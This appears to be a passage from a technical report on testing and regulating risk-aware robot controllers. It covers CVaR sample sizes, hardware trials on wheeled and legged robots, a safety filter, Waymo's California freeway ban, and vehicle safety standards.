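CVaR at α = 0.1 depends only on the worst tenth of episodes, so a test of 100 shifts estimates it from just ten. The policy that crashes in 3% of shifts has a true CVaR of 30, so it should fail a limit of 25. But it passes a 100-shift test if it crashes no more than twice, which happens 42% of the time. With 1,000 shifts it passes about one time in five, and with 10,000 about one time in 700.

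A clean record is weak evidence about CVaR unless something caps the harm from a single shift. Suppose a shift lasts half an hour and causes at most one unit of harm a second, or 1,800 units. If 100 test shifts cause no harm, the hospital can be 95% confident that CVaR is below about 530. After 3,000 such shifts the bound is 18, which is within the budget of 25. If engineers could halve the cap by making the robot return to its dock after 15 minutes, the bound would also halve.

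All these figures assume that the shifts are independent and that they took place under the same conditions the controller will meet in service. Three thousand shifts on one quiet ward are much weaker evidence than three thousand spread across the hospital and the year. Retraining changes the policy, so strictly speaking the count restarts with every update.

### Trials on robots

In the navigation paper with the cylinders, the researchers tested their policy on a physical robot, a wheeled Clearpath Jackal. They first trained the policy in simulation under a CVaR limit on episode cost, with α = 0.1 in this report's notation. They then ran a *reachability check*, using software called POLAR to calculate, for each state along recorded runs, the range of actions the neural network could output if its sensor readings were slightly wrong. They tried nine actions from that range, simulated the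 robot's motion over the next control interval, and counted the state as safe if none of the nine led to a collision. Only the range of actions is proven, because the collision test covers just a sample of it.

| | Simulation | Jackal, 500 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 98.3% | 90.0% |
| Collided | 1.7% | 8.0% |
| States that passed the check | 99.1% | 99.2% |

Collisions became almost five times as frequent on the real robot, and the check didn't detect the increase. It covers small sensor errors over one step, while a physical robot also has larger errors and delayed responses. The reported computing times imply about 91 states per run, so even with a 99% pass rate, a run contains roughly 0.7 failing states on average. The check is useful for finding weak spots before deployment, but a hospital shouldn't read its percentage as a collision rate.

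The simulated comparison doesn't show that tail limits are generally safer. The best method with an average limit collided in 4% of runs, compared with 12% and 24% for two older methods that limit CVaR. With ten routes for each of five seeds, 4% is two collisions, so the difference from the new method's 1.7% could easily be luck. In the new method, widening the tail from the worst tenth to the worst half raised collisions from 1.7% to 10%. The Jackal ran only the CVaR policy in the 500 trials, so there is no hardware comparison of the two kinds of limit.

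A *safety filter* checks each action just before the robot takes it and changes the action as little as possible to satisfy a safety condition. *DiffCVaR* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy together with such a filter, which applies CVaR to the predicted motion of the three nearest obstacles. The policy decides how to divide a fixed allowance of risk among these obstacles and how wide a margin to keep from each. In simulated crowds of 20 moving obstacles, the policy and filter together collided in 2.6% of 500 runs, compared with 45.4% for a CVaR filter with a fixed risk level and no learning, and 41.8% for an ordinary learned policy. These tests used no hardware, and the simulator gave the filter the true probabilities of the obstacles' movements, which would not be available in a real crowd.

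The method comes with a proof of safety over a whole run, but the guarantee is almost worthless at the tested setting. The allowance is 0.5 per step, and a typical successful run has about 68 steps, so even the tighter version of the bound guarantees a probability of safety of less than one in a million. Guaranteeing 95% would require an allowance of about 0.00075 per step. The 97% success rate is an experimental finding, so a buyer should ask for test evidence rather than rely on the proof.

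The clearest demonstrations of an adjustable risk setting come from legged robots. In *Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Schneider, Frey and colleagues (2023) trained a single policy that takes the degree of caution as an input, and ran it on the four-legged robot ANYmal. An operator commanded the robot to walk up steps at 1.2 metres a second. On the cautious setting, the robot did not attempt a 41 cm step in six trials out of seven. On the neutral and bold settings, it tried every time and always failed.

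At a 27 cm step, however, the robot refused only two of eight commands in the cautious setting and failed on four. In the bold setting it failed on three and succeeded on five, and in the neutral setting it failed on six. The ranking is uncertain with so few attempts, but it fits the idea that caution helps most when the robot can decline a command. Hesitation may be dangerous once the robot has started to climb.

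Zeng and Dixit (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, trained separate policies on flat simulated ground, each maximising average return with a constraint on the CVaR of the return. In simulation, the most cautious policy achieved nearly twice the risk-neutral policy's return when sensors drifted or commands arrived late, but the risk-neutral policy did best on a slope. They then ran three policies on a Unitree Go2 robot, 15 times each per terrain. These are the approximate success rates:

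| Terrain | α = 0.05 | α = 0.25 | Risk-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Ramp | 55% | 70% | 30% |
| Turf with hidden cones | 85% | 60% | 55% |

Caution helped on unfamiliar ground, but the best degree of caution varied. On the ramp, the most cautious policy took short steps and sometimes couldn't climb. On flat ground, 15 successes out of 15 are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 18%.

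To avoid choosing α by hand, Zeng and Dixit had the robot try each policy in turn and keep whichever earned the most reward. It usually found that policy within two minutes. On the turf, though, it ruled out the most cautious policy, with which it had stayed upright most often, because the other two earned more reward per second. The selection is based on average reward, even though training took more than the average into account. Zeng and Dixit acknowledge that this way of selecting a policy overlooks risk.

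Extreme settings of the dial can also be unreliable. In Groom and colleagues' simulations of a robot with an arm, performance got much worse when CVaR covered less than the worst 5% of predicted outcomes, perhaps because the critic's estimates of those outcomes were too noisy. An operator who sets caution to the maximum for a delicate job may therefore get worse performance. The manufacturer should test every setting that the operator can select.

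For both legged robots, the caution applied to return, which included penalties for things such as collisions or unsteady movement, and there was no separate budget for harm. Of the three hardware trials, only the Jackal's used a policy trained under a limit on episode cost.

### Waymo and the construction closures

Waymo's driverless taxis show that a system can perform well on average and still pose a serious hazard. The company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, reported by Fortune that November, found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from the state's freeways, calling the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that cars had repeatedly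 driven into active work zones and that one had tried to pass a police traffic break.

Waymo says that no collisions or injuries resulted. Although the order covered only California, the company then paused freeway rides everywhere. It had been offering them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California ban* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

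The department's decision doesn't contradict the crash record, because a hazard confined to a few places and times can be serious there and still barely affect an average over hundreds of millions of miles. The remedy was to stop operating where the hazard occurs, which no risk measure provides. It's impossible to tell from the episode what objective Waymo uses in training, and a car trained under any of the three limits could make the same mistake if its training had covered closures poorly.

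### What rules and standards require

Official rules draw on both ways of judging safety. ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the sensing or software isn't good enough for the situation. It defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from such hazards. Engineers have to reduce the risk in scenarios they know to be hazardous and also search for hazardous scenarios that nobody has identified yet. That search addresses the gap that a reweighted model leaves. The standard also allows the use of averages, since a manufacturer may include a comparison with human accident rates among its criteria for acceptable risk.

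UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, comes closer to a hard rule. The system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable, judged by what a competent and careful human driver could prevent. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a similar benchmark, but its standard is an overall level of safety at least equal to that of careful and competent drivers, with safer roads as a result. A fleet could meet the British standard on average despite a recurrent fault that the UN rule forbids.

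The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles require that they pose no unreasonable risk, and give an indicative figure of one death per ten million hours of operation. By the earlier calculation, a manufacturer would need about 30 million hours without a death to demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence. At an average of 20 miles an hour, that is 600 million miles, more than twice the distance in Waymo's analysis. Road tests before launch can't provide this much evidence, so manufacturers seeking approval have to rely largely on simulation and on the analysis of particular hazards.

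The EU's AI Act, which addresses the question most directly, requires providers of high-risk systems to ensure that the remaining risk is acceptable for each hazard and overall. These duties are not yet in force. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The Act leaves most requirements for road vehicles to vehicle law.

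None of these rules prescribes CVaR or any other risk measure for training. A designer who has to satisfy a hazard-by-hazard test should still set separate budgets for contact, falls and blocked exits, so that the robot can't offset one kind of harm against another. But separate budgets require more testing. If the hospital wants 95% confidence that all three rates are below 1 in 1,000, and divides the 5% chance of error equally among them, it needs about 4,100 clean shifts instead of 3,000.
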